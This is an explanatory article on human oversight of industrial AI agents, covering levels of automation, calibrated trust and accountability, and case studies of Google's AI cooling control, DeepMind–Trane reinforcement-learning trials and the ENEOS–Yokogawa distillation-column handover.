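# Human oversight of industrial AI agents and how their authority is widened

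## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight of industrial AI agents is how people direct, watch and stop software that acts on physical equipment or on a company's operations. An AI agent is a program that takes in measurements, chooses an action and can carry it out, such as opening a valve, changing the speed of a cooling pump, steering a haul truck or placing an order with a supplier. Companies increasingly let these systems act without asking a person each time, and the people who used to make the decisions now supervise. Someone has to set an agent's authority by deciding what it may do by itself, on what evidence and within what limits, and someone has to be accountable when the supervisor misses a failure.

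A person overseeing an AI agent is usually described as in, on or out of "the loop", the repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. The difference can be illustrated with the valve that lets fresh water into a steam boiler's drum to replace what leaves as steam. The boiler overheats if the drum holds too little water, and water gets into the steam pipes if it holds too much. Suppose an AI agent calculates that the valve, now 40 per cent open, should go to 43.

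With a **human in the loop**, the agent displays a proposal on the operator's screen to move the valve from 40 to 43 per cent. It sends the command only after the operator checks the water level and approves. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the valve stays at 40, so a veto takes no effort. In the most cautious version, advisory mode, the software only recommends the change and the operator makes it by hand.

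With a **human on the loop**, the agent chooses 43 per cent and moves the valve without anyone approving that particular change. The operator can see the change on the screen and can push the valve back or switch the agent off. The operator still has a veto, but it now depends on noticing the change, and an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed.

With a **human out of the loop**, the agent moves the valve and nobody is monitoring it closely enough to intervene in time. An engineer may read the log the next morning, but only other automatic equipment can catch a mistake in time.

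Proposing, approving, executing and vetoing are decision rights, meaning recognised authority over a given kind of action. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE paper on automation in aviation, sorts systems by who suggests, who decides, who acts and who can only veto. In a plant, it matters just as much who has the right to set the operating limits, the range within which the agent may act without approval. An engineer might allow the boiler agent to keep the valve anywhere between 30 and 60 per cent and to move it by no more than five points a minute. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, calls the people who hold this right "human in command". They may never look at an individual valve, but they set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must call for help.

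### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than the phrase. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do one-off seabed jobs on its own, so the practical course was to give the machine the well-defined parts of a job and leave the planning and the unpredictable parts to a person, who would send occasional instructions instead of steering continuously. Engineers call this supervisory control, by analogy with a supervisor and a subordinate.

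Later writers took a ten-level scale from the report. In the version they usually reprint, the computer offers no help at level one. At level four it suggests one course of action, and at level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At level seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards, at level eight it reports only when asked, and at level nine only when it chooses to. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the person. The supervisor moves from in the loop to on the loop between levels five and six, and has less control at higher levels until none remains at level ten.

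Two decades later, Sheridan helped replace the single scale with a separate one for each function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different level. At the boiler, sensors measure the water level and software predicts where it is heading, both without human help. The operator decides what to do, and a motor turns the valve. Three of the four functions are almost fully automatic, but the operator is clearly in the loop because he or she still makes the decision.

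The same paper proposes that designers choose a level of automation first by how it affects operators' workload, grasp of the situation, skills and tendency to automation complacency (monitoring a system poorly because it has usually worked). Designers would then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The term "on the loop" came into use with military drones. For American officers, the loop was the cycle of a combat decision: observe, orient, decide, act. By 2009, US Air Force planners expected computers to complete that cycle in fractions of a second, while people monitored the execution of certain decisions instead of making each one. Staffing was another motive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* quoted Colonel Brandon Baker, the service's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, on the need to move from one pilot per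 aircraft to one person in charge of a fleet of small ones. A human would still make decisions on airstrikes. Industrial companies have the same two motives, since some processes move faster than an operator can and one operator may have hundreds of valves to look after.

### What an agent in a plant can touch

NIST, the US standards agency, defines operational technology in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. In a process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, this technology is arranged in layers, and an agent's authority depends heavily on which layer it can write to.

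Closest to the equipment are the basic controllers. The commonest is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which holds one measured quantity at a target called the setpoint. It takes the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes a correction from it:

output = Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to an error that persists, and the third to one that is changing quickly. Engineers choose the three constants when they tune the controller, which then repeats the calculation continually. In this arrangement, called closed-loop control, the controller reads the process and changes it directly, with no person between measurement and action. Even in a plant without AI, controllers already make a great many small adjustments that nobody approves.

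One controller can also set another's target. PERA's *Process Controllers Under Attack* describes a boiler in which one PID controller monitors the water level in the drum and outputs a setpoint for the flow of incoming water. A second controller measures that flow and adjusts the valve until the flow matches the setpoint. The calculation also uses a measurement of the steam leaving the boiler, so the water supply responds to a rise in demand before the level falls.

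"The AI controls the valve" could therefore describe an agent that changes the flow setpoint or one that commands the valve directly. If the agent changes the setpoint, the second controller still adjusts the valve from moment to moment, opening it further when pressure in the supply pipe drops so that the flow stays the same. If the agent sends a direct valve command, such as the 43 per cent above, the flow varies with the pressure, and the agent has to detect and correct any drift itself. If an agent crashes after changing a setpoint, the controller keeps working, though perhaps with a slightly wrong target. If it crashes while commanding the valve directly, the valve stays stuck while demand for steam changes, unless a fallback takes over, meaning the conventional control or safe state that replaces the AI when it fails.

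Many plants run advanced process control above the basic controllers. This software uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust several setpoints together, for instance to keep a distillation column near its maximum output without spoiling the product. Operators monitor and run all of it through the distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and screens that also lets them switch a controller to manual.

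The remaining layers handle abnormal conditions. An alarm tells the operator that a measurement has passed a limit, but it protects nothing unless somebody responds. An interlock acts automatically. It might cut off the burner when the drum runs low, or stop a pump from starting against a closed valve. The most serious hazards usually have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so that a fault in the DCS does not disable the protection too. People are deliberately kept out of the loop here. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve full automation partly for such cases, where humans are physically too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. They also cite recent ISO guidance that considers putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The agent could not change these functions, so they would still protect against its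 mistakes.

### Why one level for a whole plant misleads

So "our plant runs at level seven" conveys very little. The same boiler agent might trim the water flow by two per cent on its own during steady running, need approval for a change of ten per cent, have no authority during start-up, and have no connection at all to the low-water shutdown. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure operators to run several modes at once and to switch between them. They put predictive maintenance and steady-state operation under a human on the loop, and the restoration of service after a failure under a human in the loop, because an error there could do major harm. The Air Force planners of 2009 similarly wanted commanders to set a drone's autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people.

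Time is the condition that organisations most easily overlook. A supervisor is on the loop only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act before it does damage. An operator who is also watching six other units, and typically needs four minutes to do this, is out of the loop for a drum that can run dry in two, regardless of job description. With the same screen, the same operator is on the loop for a tank that takes an hour to overflow.

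Some researchers would drop levels of automation altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, draw on twenty years of simulator studies of process control. They argue that protections, controllers, scripts and programs work in combination in the process industries, and that assigning the combination to a level is guesswork. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had learned this from experience. These airlines began with strict definitions of automation levels but concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. Nobody at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling found the levels useful when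 a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger put the question to the room.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question the evidence for levels of automation. If levels are to guide design, a given level should predict how well people will perform, and a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues reported such patterns. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of its 18 studies used participants who were not students. The patterns largely disappeared when they examined those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. In that experiment, routine performance and workload did not change consistently as automation increased, though the operators' awareness of the situation changed markedly.

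Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, who had conceded many of the weaknesses but defended the levels as convenient and the best the discipline could offer designers. The car industry's well-known levels of driving automation supported his case. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that those levels are an agreed simplification that leaves out automatic emergency braking. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people took the published descriptions more seriously than expected. The criticism seems right about prediction, at least for complex plants. It is weaker against using a level as shorthand for who approves what, provided the shorthand covers one kind of action under one set of conditions.

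### Five roles for the user

Ladders of autonomy have returned with agents built on language models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known recent one, which names each level after the user's role. Its running example is an agent that researches an economic question on a computer; the right-hand column below applies the roles to a boiler house.

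| User's role | Who does what | At the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request and does nothing without approval | The operator sets the flow and asks the agent for a forecast |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over the agent's work at any time | The agent minds the water, the operator minds the burners and can take the water back |
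| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over | The agent plans the day's steam output and asks which boiler to rest |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | The agent runs the boilers and asks before shutting one down |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch | The operator watches, and can only stop the agent outright |

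The role names can be misleading. An approver in this scheme approves only a short list of actions, and is on the loop or out of it for all the rest. "Consultant" is more confusing, because the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets these roles beside an older ladder in which the consultant is the AI, at a lower level and with much less freedom. The scheme also has no separate level for a very common industrial arrangement, in which a control-room supervisor leaves the agent alone but can reverse any single action. This supervisor has more power than the observer and shares less of the work than the collaborator.

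Feng and colleagues' scheme separates what an agent can do from what its owner lets it do. It holds the model, tools and task constant across all five levels and varies only the user's involvement. An owner can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a crude one run unattended on a narrow job. A better model is therefore no reason in itself for wider authority, which somebody still has to decide to grant. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment and would need renewing if either changed. In a plant, a new version of the software or a replacement pump that behaves differently would be a reason to review the agent's authority.

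The record of approvals is the most obvious evidence that might justify giving an agent more authority. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them safely, and that frequent overrides may call for tighter constraints. This is sensible, but a long run of approvals could mean either that the agent was right each time or that the operator had stopped looking, a problem Feng and colleagues describe as meaningless rubber-stamping. To tell which, a company has to compare the approved actions with what happened in the plant afterwards, or find out whether its operators catch bad proposals.

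### Calibrated trust

Whether an operator catches an agent's error depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, but an operator may trust a controller and still not use it because switching it on takes too long.

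The goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on automation where they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust leads people to reject automation that works, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

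A single overall opinion of a system cannot be well calibrated if the system is good at some things and poor at others. Lee and See therefore ask how specific a person's trust is to particular functions and moments. The boiler operator should trust the agent to handle steady demand but doubt it during start-up, and should trust it less while a flow meter is giving odd readings. Operators can make these distinctions by drawing on the agent's past results, some understanding of how it works, and knowledge of what its designers built it for. That last kind of knowledge is easy to leave out of training, but it is how an operator learns that the agent was never designed to handle start-up.

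### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the agent lowers the water flow one night, the operator misses the change, and the boiler is damaged. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several things by "responsible".

Responsibility here means the duty to carry out a particular task. The operator was responsible for watching the drum level, a technician for maintaining the flow meter, and an engineer for choosing the agent's operating limits. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it can fall on someone who did not cause the outcome. The plant manager who agreed to let the agent act without approval at night is accountable for that decision, even if the manager was asleep when the boiler failed. Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, a fine or a conviction, and it varies by jurisdiction.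 It may fall on the company that employs these people or on the software supplier. Some laws also impose specific duties of human oversight.

The software caused the change in flow, but it cannot explain itself to an inquiry, as a manager must, or bear a penalty. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. Responsibility is most blurred when the operator is on the loop. The log shows who decided when an operator approves each action, but when the agent acts alone and the operator does not object, it shows an omission by the person on shift. The decision to widen the agent's authority, which put the operator in that position, may be recorded in the minutes of a meeting held months earlier.

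## How Google moved data-centre cooling from advice to direct control

Google has publicly described how its operators approved an AI system's decisions and how they later stopped doing so. Servers in a data centre give off heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry it away. Chillers cool water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors, mostly by evaporation. In 2016, an AI system advised Google's operators on how to run this equipment. By 2018, the AI was running the equipment itself under the operators' supervision.

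### Advice in 2016

Google had been applying machine learning to its data centres for two years when researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined the work. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, gave three reasons why fixed rules control cooling poorly. The machines affect one another in ways that are often hard to predict with formulas or intuition. Nobody can write a rule for every combination of weather and demand. Each data centre also has its own layout and equipment, so settings that suit one may not suit another.

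Their system learned from records that thousands of sensors had already collected, including temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. It used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict a standard measure called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.10 means that for every unit of energy the computers use, the building uses another 0.10 units for cooling, electrical losses and everything else. Two further sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check possible recommendations against the operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

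In a test at one working data centre, engineers turned the recommendations on and off. With them on, the site used 40 per cent less energy for cooling and reached its lowest recorded PUE. The building's total energy overhead fell by a smaller 15 per cent, because cooling was only part of it. That cut would lower a PUE of 1.10 to 1.085. Evans and Gao supported the result with a graph of one typical day, which is good evidence that the recommendations had an effect but weak evidence of the savings over a year.

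### Why the operators wanted to stop carrying out the advice

Operators learned from the system, for instance, to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of concentrating it on fewer. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, and that request led to direct control.

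Joe Kava, then Google's vice president of data centres, said that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more to an AI. That trust helped, but the reason to change an arrangement that was already saving energy was the operators' workload. The later system chooses a new set of actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and no operator could review each set carefully while doing another job.

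Handing over control for this reason needs some care, because the effort the operators wanted to avoid was also the check on the AI. Once they stopped vetting each action, something else had to provide that check. Gamble and Gao describe the replacement in some detail, but they do not say who at Google approved the change or what results the system had to achieve first.

### The five-minute cycle

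The 2018 system ran on Google's cloud computers, away from the cooling plant. Each cycle had four steps:

1. The cloud system collected a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded combinations that broke its safety constraints and chose, from the rest, the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
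4. The cloud system sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints and then carried them out.

The cycle repeated every five minutes with new measurements, so the AI could correct a poor choice if its effects showed up in the data. The AI controlled the cooling in a closed loop, while human operators supervised it and could intervene, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

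Google surrounded the cycle with eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud system checks the chosen actions against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system checks them again against its own |
| Constant communication | The cloud AI and the physical plant stay in continuous contact |
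| Continuous monitoring | Monitoring looks for any breach of the safety constraints while the AI is in control |
| Automatic failover | The plant goes to a neutral state if the AI does breach a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | The handover during a failover avoids sudden changes to the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics | Conventional automation is ready to run the cooling when the AI leaves control |
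| Human override | An operator's command takes precedence over any AI action, and operators can end AI control at any time |

Of the eight safeguards, only human override depends on someone noticing a problem at the time. The other seven can work when the operator isn't watching, which is necessary once operators no longer have to check constantly. Operators still had a great deal of authority, but they exercised most of it in advance by writing the constraints.

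The double check guards against a fault in the cloud software, since the local system can reject an instruction that the cloud system sent in error. It does not protect against a hazard that nobody included in either system's rules. Uncertainty estimation has a similar gap, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. For those cases Google relied on monitoring and on the operator, whose ability to help would depend on how quickly a server hall heats up after a bad decision. Gamble and Gao do not report how quickly this happens, or how often operators or the automatic failover took control from the AI.

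### More authority within narrower limits

Gamble and Gao write that when Google let the AI act directly, it deliberately confined the system to a "narrower operating regime" for safety and reliability, and accepted smaller energy savings in return. An operator vetting advice can reject an unusual suggestion, so a bad one does little harm. Once the software carries out its own suggestions, the limits have to block some of the actions an operator would have rejected.

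Even so, the savings grew from 12 per cent over the historical baseline when direct control began to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured the improvement in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power needed for each ton of cooling. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, equal to roughly 3.5 kilowatts. For example, a plant that needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need about 0.53 after a 12 per cent improvement and 0.42 after a 30 per cent one.

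Google attributed the gain to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. Weather may also have contributed. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the AI learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The nine months did not cover every season, and the published graph does not separate the effect of better decisions from that of cold air.

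The 40 per cent figure from 2016 and the 30 per cent figure from 2018 measure different things. The 2016 figure is the fall in cooling energy at one data centre when engineers turned the recommendations on. The 2018 figure is the improvement in energy per ton of cooling, measured against past performance, for a system working in several data centres. The difference between them therefore does not show that the narrower limits reduced Google's savings by ten percentage points.

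Google planned to widen the limits "as the technology matures" and expected larger savings when it did. It published no test of maturity, such as a number of months without a failover. The rise in savings from 12 to 30 per cent also shows that an agent can become more useful without wider limits if it learns to work better within its existing ones.

### The trials with Trane

Four years later, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gave a fuller account of how such limits work in practice. It reported two live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One was at a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other was at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Demand for cooling changes more in such places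 than in a Google data centre, because people come and go.

The agent used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program uses the results of actions to learn which choices bring the most reward over time. It was rewarded for low energy use by the chiller plant. Every five minutes the agent chose values for up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. The existing controllers then worked towards those targets. Luo and colleagues call the agent's outputs "recommendations", but once an operator had enabled AI control, the building's system ran its safety checks and carried them out without anyone having to approve each one.

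The engineers and facility managers set 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The agent could always obey the limits on its actions, such as never setting a chiller above a given temperature, but it had to forecast whether an action would break the limits on sensor readings, since a setting that looks harmless now may leave the water too warm 15 minutes later.

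At each step the agent generated up to about 100,000 combinations that satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the results of each. The networks had the same design but different starting values, so the spread of their answers gave a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit on a measurement, the agent kept a combination only if

average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

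Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the networks' predictions average 44.5°F. If the spread of the predictions is 0.3°F, adding it to the average gives 44.8°F and the combination passes. If the spread is 0.8°F, the total is 45.3°F and the agent discards the combination. From the combinations that remained, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty.

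About 5 per cent of the time, though, the agent explored, favouring actions that looked promising but uncertain because trying them would produce useful data. It explored only among combinations that had passed the constraint checks.

Before putting a new model in control, the team tested whether it could predict the effects of its actions. Early versions predicted energy use well from the state of the building, but their predictions did not depend on the cooling settings, because the conventional controller had rarely varied them in the historical records. Such a model would have scored well on ordinary measures of accuracy but been useless for choosing actions. The team therefore wrote tests from engineering knowledge, such as whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when the number of running chillers went from two to one. The combined score on these tests became the main factor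 in deciding whether to deploy a model.

Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never before needed to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote contradicted one another, which left the agent with no permitted action on some cycles. Others were stricter than the managers' own practice. When the team compared the agent's decisions with the conventional controller's, they found the conventional controller taking actions that the agent's constraints forbade. The team and Trane then relaxed those constraints.

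This is an unusually clear record of people widening an agent's limits and of their evidence for doing so. The engineers widened the limits because they had found them stricter than the ones the building already ran under, not because the agent had performed well. That is a sound reason so long as the conventional controller's own actions were safe.

The agent also had less authority over some decisions than others. Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a decision about how many to run had effects that lasted well beyond the agent's 15-minute forecasts. The engineers used hand-written rules for that decision. They left the order in which the chillers took turns running, which changes only every few weeks, outside the system.

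Conventional control was the default at both sites. AI control began only when an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. It ended automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it could find no action to propose because of a software fault or conflicting constraints. The DeepMind and Google team and Trane could also each turn the agent off if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing. After that, only Trane could let the agent resume, by flipping the switch again.

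The agent and the conventional controller ran each facility on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept to the constraints on sensor measurements most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

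These savings are smaller than those Google reported for its data centres, but they come from a much stronger comparison. The engineers had also tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the agent was compared with better control than many buildings have. Its advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near capacity and the agent had few options. The trials took place while temperatures were changing between seasons, so they do not show what the agent would save over a full year.

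The agent learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, so the agent set the chiller to 47°F and the supply came out at 45°F. An operator who saw the 47°F setting and knew only the limit could reasonably have overridden a correct decision. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the agent's learned correction would have become an error.

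### Was the 2018 system reinforcement learning?

Many accounts describe Google's 2018 system as reinforcement learning. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) used that label in the month of the announcement. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and a search for the best one. That description would also fit predictive control, in which software forecasts results with a model and picks the best option without learning by trial and error.

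The strongest evidence for calling the system reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, who describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as "similar to the one used" in Google's data centres. The two algorithms could still differ, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the data-centre system as a confirmed case without a public primary source, which seems right given the record.

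The label matters to supervisors because of exploration, in which an agent chooses an action because it is uncertain about the result. The Trane agent sometimes did this. The 2018 post does not mention exploration and describes the opposite policy, in which the AI drops actions it has low confidence in. A company considering either kind of system should ask whether it will ever experiment on the live plant, how often, and within which limits, since an operator may otherwise mistake an experiment for a fault.

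### What runs now, and who has checked it

Google has published much less about the system's later years. Its current page on data-centre sustainability, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives an average PUE of 1.09 across the company's data centres in 2025 and does not mention AI control of cooling. Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve* mentions AI being used for "fine-tuned cooling" but does not explain whether the software gives advice or controls the cooling directly. Neither says whether Google widened the limits as it had planned.

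The PUE figure cannot settle the question either. It is far better than the industry average of 1.52 reported by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, but building design and climate also affect PUE. Donnellan and colleagues advise against using it to compare a few differing facilities.

Other data-centre operators can now buy this kind of control. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute, lists products from Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics that set cooling equipment automatically. Vigilent has used machine learning for cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage. It attributes this to guardrails and to a fallback that turns the cooling up to full if the AI has a problem. This wastes energy but protects the servers,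 which is sensible where overheating is the main danger. The staged trials in chemical plants could not rely on the same fallback, because running those processes at full is not safe.

Most operators remain unwilling to give AI direct control. Uptime's 2025 survey asked 630 respondents what they would let an AI do if it had been adequately trained on historical data. Only 35 per cent would let it control equipment, while 73 per cent would let it analyse sensor data and alarms. Common objections to AI in these facilities include loss of control, opaque decisions and a lack of accountability. Donnellan and colleagues found that expectations of AI's operational benefits then fell slightly in 2026.

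Smolaks expects operators to prefer advisory products in the short term because these build confidence, even though they save less. Google's operators also began with advice, but their experience suggests that buyers may overlook the ongoing work it creates. A company that plans to stay in advisory mode has to give someone time to judge the advice and carry it out.

Independent evidence on the savings is scarce. The developers produced the 2016 and 2018 figures themselves, and Trane and DeepMind staff wrote up the trials they had run. Rawat's outside review treats the Trane work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout, and adds no new measurements. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings reported for AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. It also notes that the industry's best-known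 benchmark is still Google's 40 per cent from 2016, when operators carried out the recommendations by hand.

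## Reinforcement learning in a chemical plant and a gas plant

In January 2022, an AI system took control of two valves that operators had adjusted by hand on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it was still controlling them in 2026. The companies behind it have described the stages of the handover in more detail than Google did for its data centres. The hazards are also greater than in a data centre, because the column handles a flammable hydrocarbon.

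The column belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in August 2020. The ENEOS group bought that part of JSR's business in April 2022 and named it ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of distributed control systems, supplied the AI, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the trial.

### Two valves that operators still worked by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation heats a mixture so that the substance with the lower boiling point rises as vapour and leaves the rest behind. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so a good separation needs steady conditions, including a steady level of liquid in the column. Some of the heat is recovered waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money to make. The operators had to keep the liquid level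 steady, keep the product pure and use as much waste heat as they could. Rain could upset all three by cooling the equipment.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night. The plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controllers. Yokogawa (2022) attributes the failure to known weaknesses in these methods. PID control works poorly under several disturbances at once, and advanced process control works poorly when liquids vaporise quickly or the raw material changes a great deal.

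Sakura's team looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators, had a clear goal and useful data, and mattered for quality and energy use. It did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. Choosing such a process helped with oversight, because people who work the same valves 96 times a day can tell a sensible proposal from a strange one. It also gave the AI a fairly easy comparison, since the AI had to outperform busy operators and not a well-tuned automatic controller like the one in the Trane trials.

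### How the controller learned

Reinforcement learning, the method in the Trane trials, needs a reward for the program to maximise. For a column like this one, a simple reward might be:

reward = − a × (level error)² − b × (steam used) − c × (impurity above the limit)

Training produces a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into valve positions. The weights a, b and c determine how the policy trades one goal against another. If b is too high, for example, the controller saves steam by letting the level drift. Whoever chooses the weights therefore makes once, in advance, the trade-off that operators used to make every 15 minutes. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), called the design of the reward the key to the whole method when Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption. Yokogawa did not disclose the reward in its announcements.

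The algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa (2018) developed with NAIST. It is designed to handle the size of chemical plants. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Plant-wide Control of Vinyl Acetate Monomer Process* that a plant has so many units and flows that ordinary reinforcement learning needs a vast number of samples and a prohibitive amount of computing. For example, ten valves with five possible moves each allow almost ten million combinations. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the choice into parts, which in this example could leave 50 single-valve moves to evaluate. "Kernel" means that it judges a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones. "Dynamic policy programming" means that it improves the policy gradually, with a penalty for large changes from the previous version.

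Researchers first tried the FKDPP algorithm on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes this standard test model as having eight sections and recycling ethylene and acetic acid, so that a change in one place later disturbs another. In 2019 Yokogawa moved to real equipment, a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks and the controller has to hold the level in the lowest. According to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, FKDPP can build a usable controller in about 30 learning trials. Even 30 would be too many on a working column, since early trials include bad decisions.

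*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey of the field, contrasts reinforcement learning with predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem while the plant runs. That problem can become too large when the process has many random disturbances. Reinforcement learning does most of the computing beforehand, so the finished policy responds quickly. The survey describes a close relative of FKDPP as model-free, meaning that it learns which actions score well without first building a model to forecast the plant. This could make supervision harder, because an operator who doubts a predictive controller can look at its forecast, while a model-free policy may output only the valve position. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits but doesn't describe what the operator sees.

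### From simulator to direct control

The companies moved the controller towards direct control in stages.

| Stage | Who moved the valves | What the companies checked |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a simulator | Operators, as before | Whether the AI could control a simulated column |
| Engineering review | Operators, as before | Whether its choices were stable, safe, explicable and likely to save energy |
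| Advice, for six months | Operators, who entered the settings they accepted | Whether the real column responded as expected |
| Closed-loop trial, 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The AI | Whether it could run for 35 days and make saleable product |
| Extended trial, to March 2023 | The AI | Whether it stayed stable through the seasons and after maintenance |
| Routine use, from March 2023 | The AI | Continued performance |

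In the review, engineers ran the controller on past operating data to check whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then fed it live data to check whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the model went back for more training.

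Old records can show what the AI would have proposed, but not how the column would have responded, because it was running on different settings. The six months of advice provided some of the missing evidence, as operators read each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

The advisory stage could not test the settings that operators rejected, because they entered only the ones they accepted. The companies' accounts do not include the number of rejected recommendations or the results that would have ended the stage early or extended it. The published tests are questions that engineers answered by judgement, without numerical thresholds.

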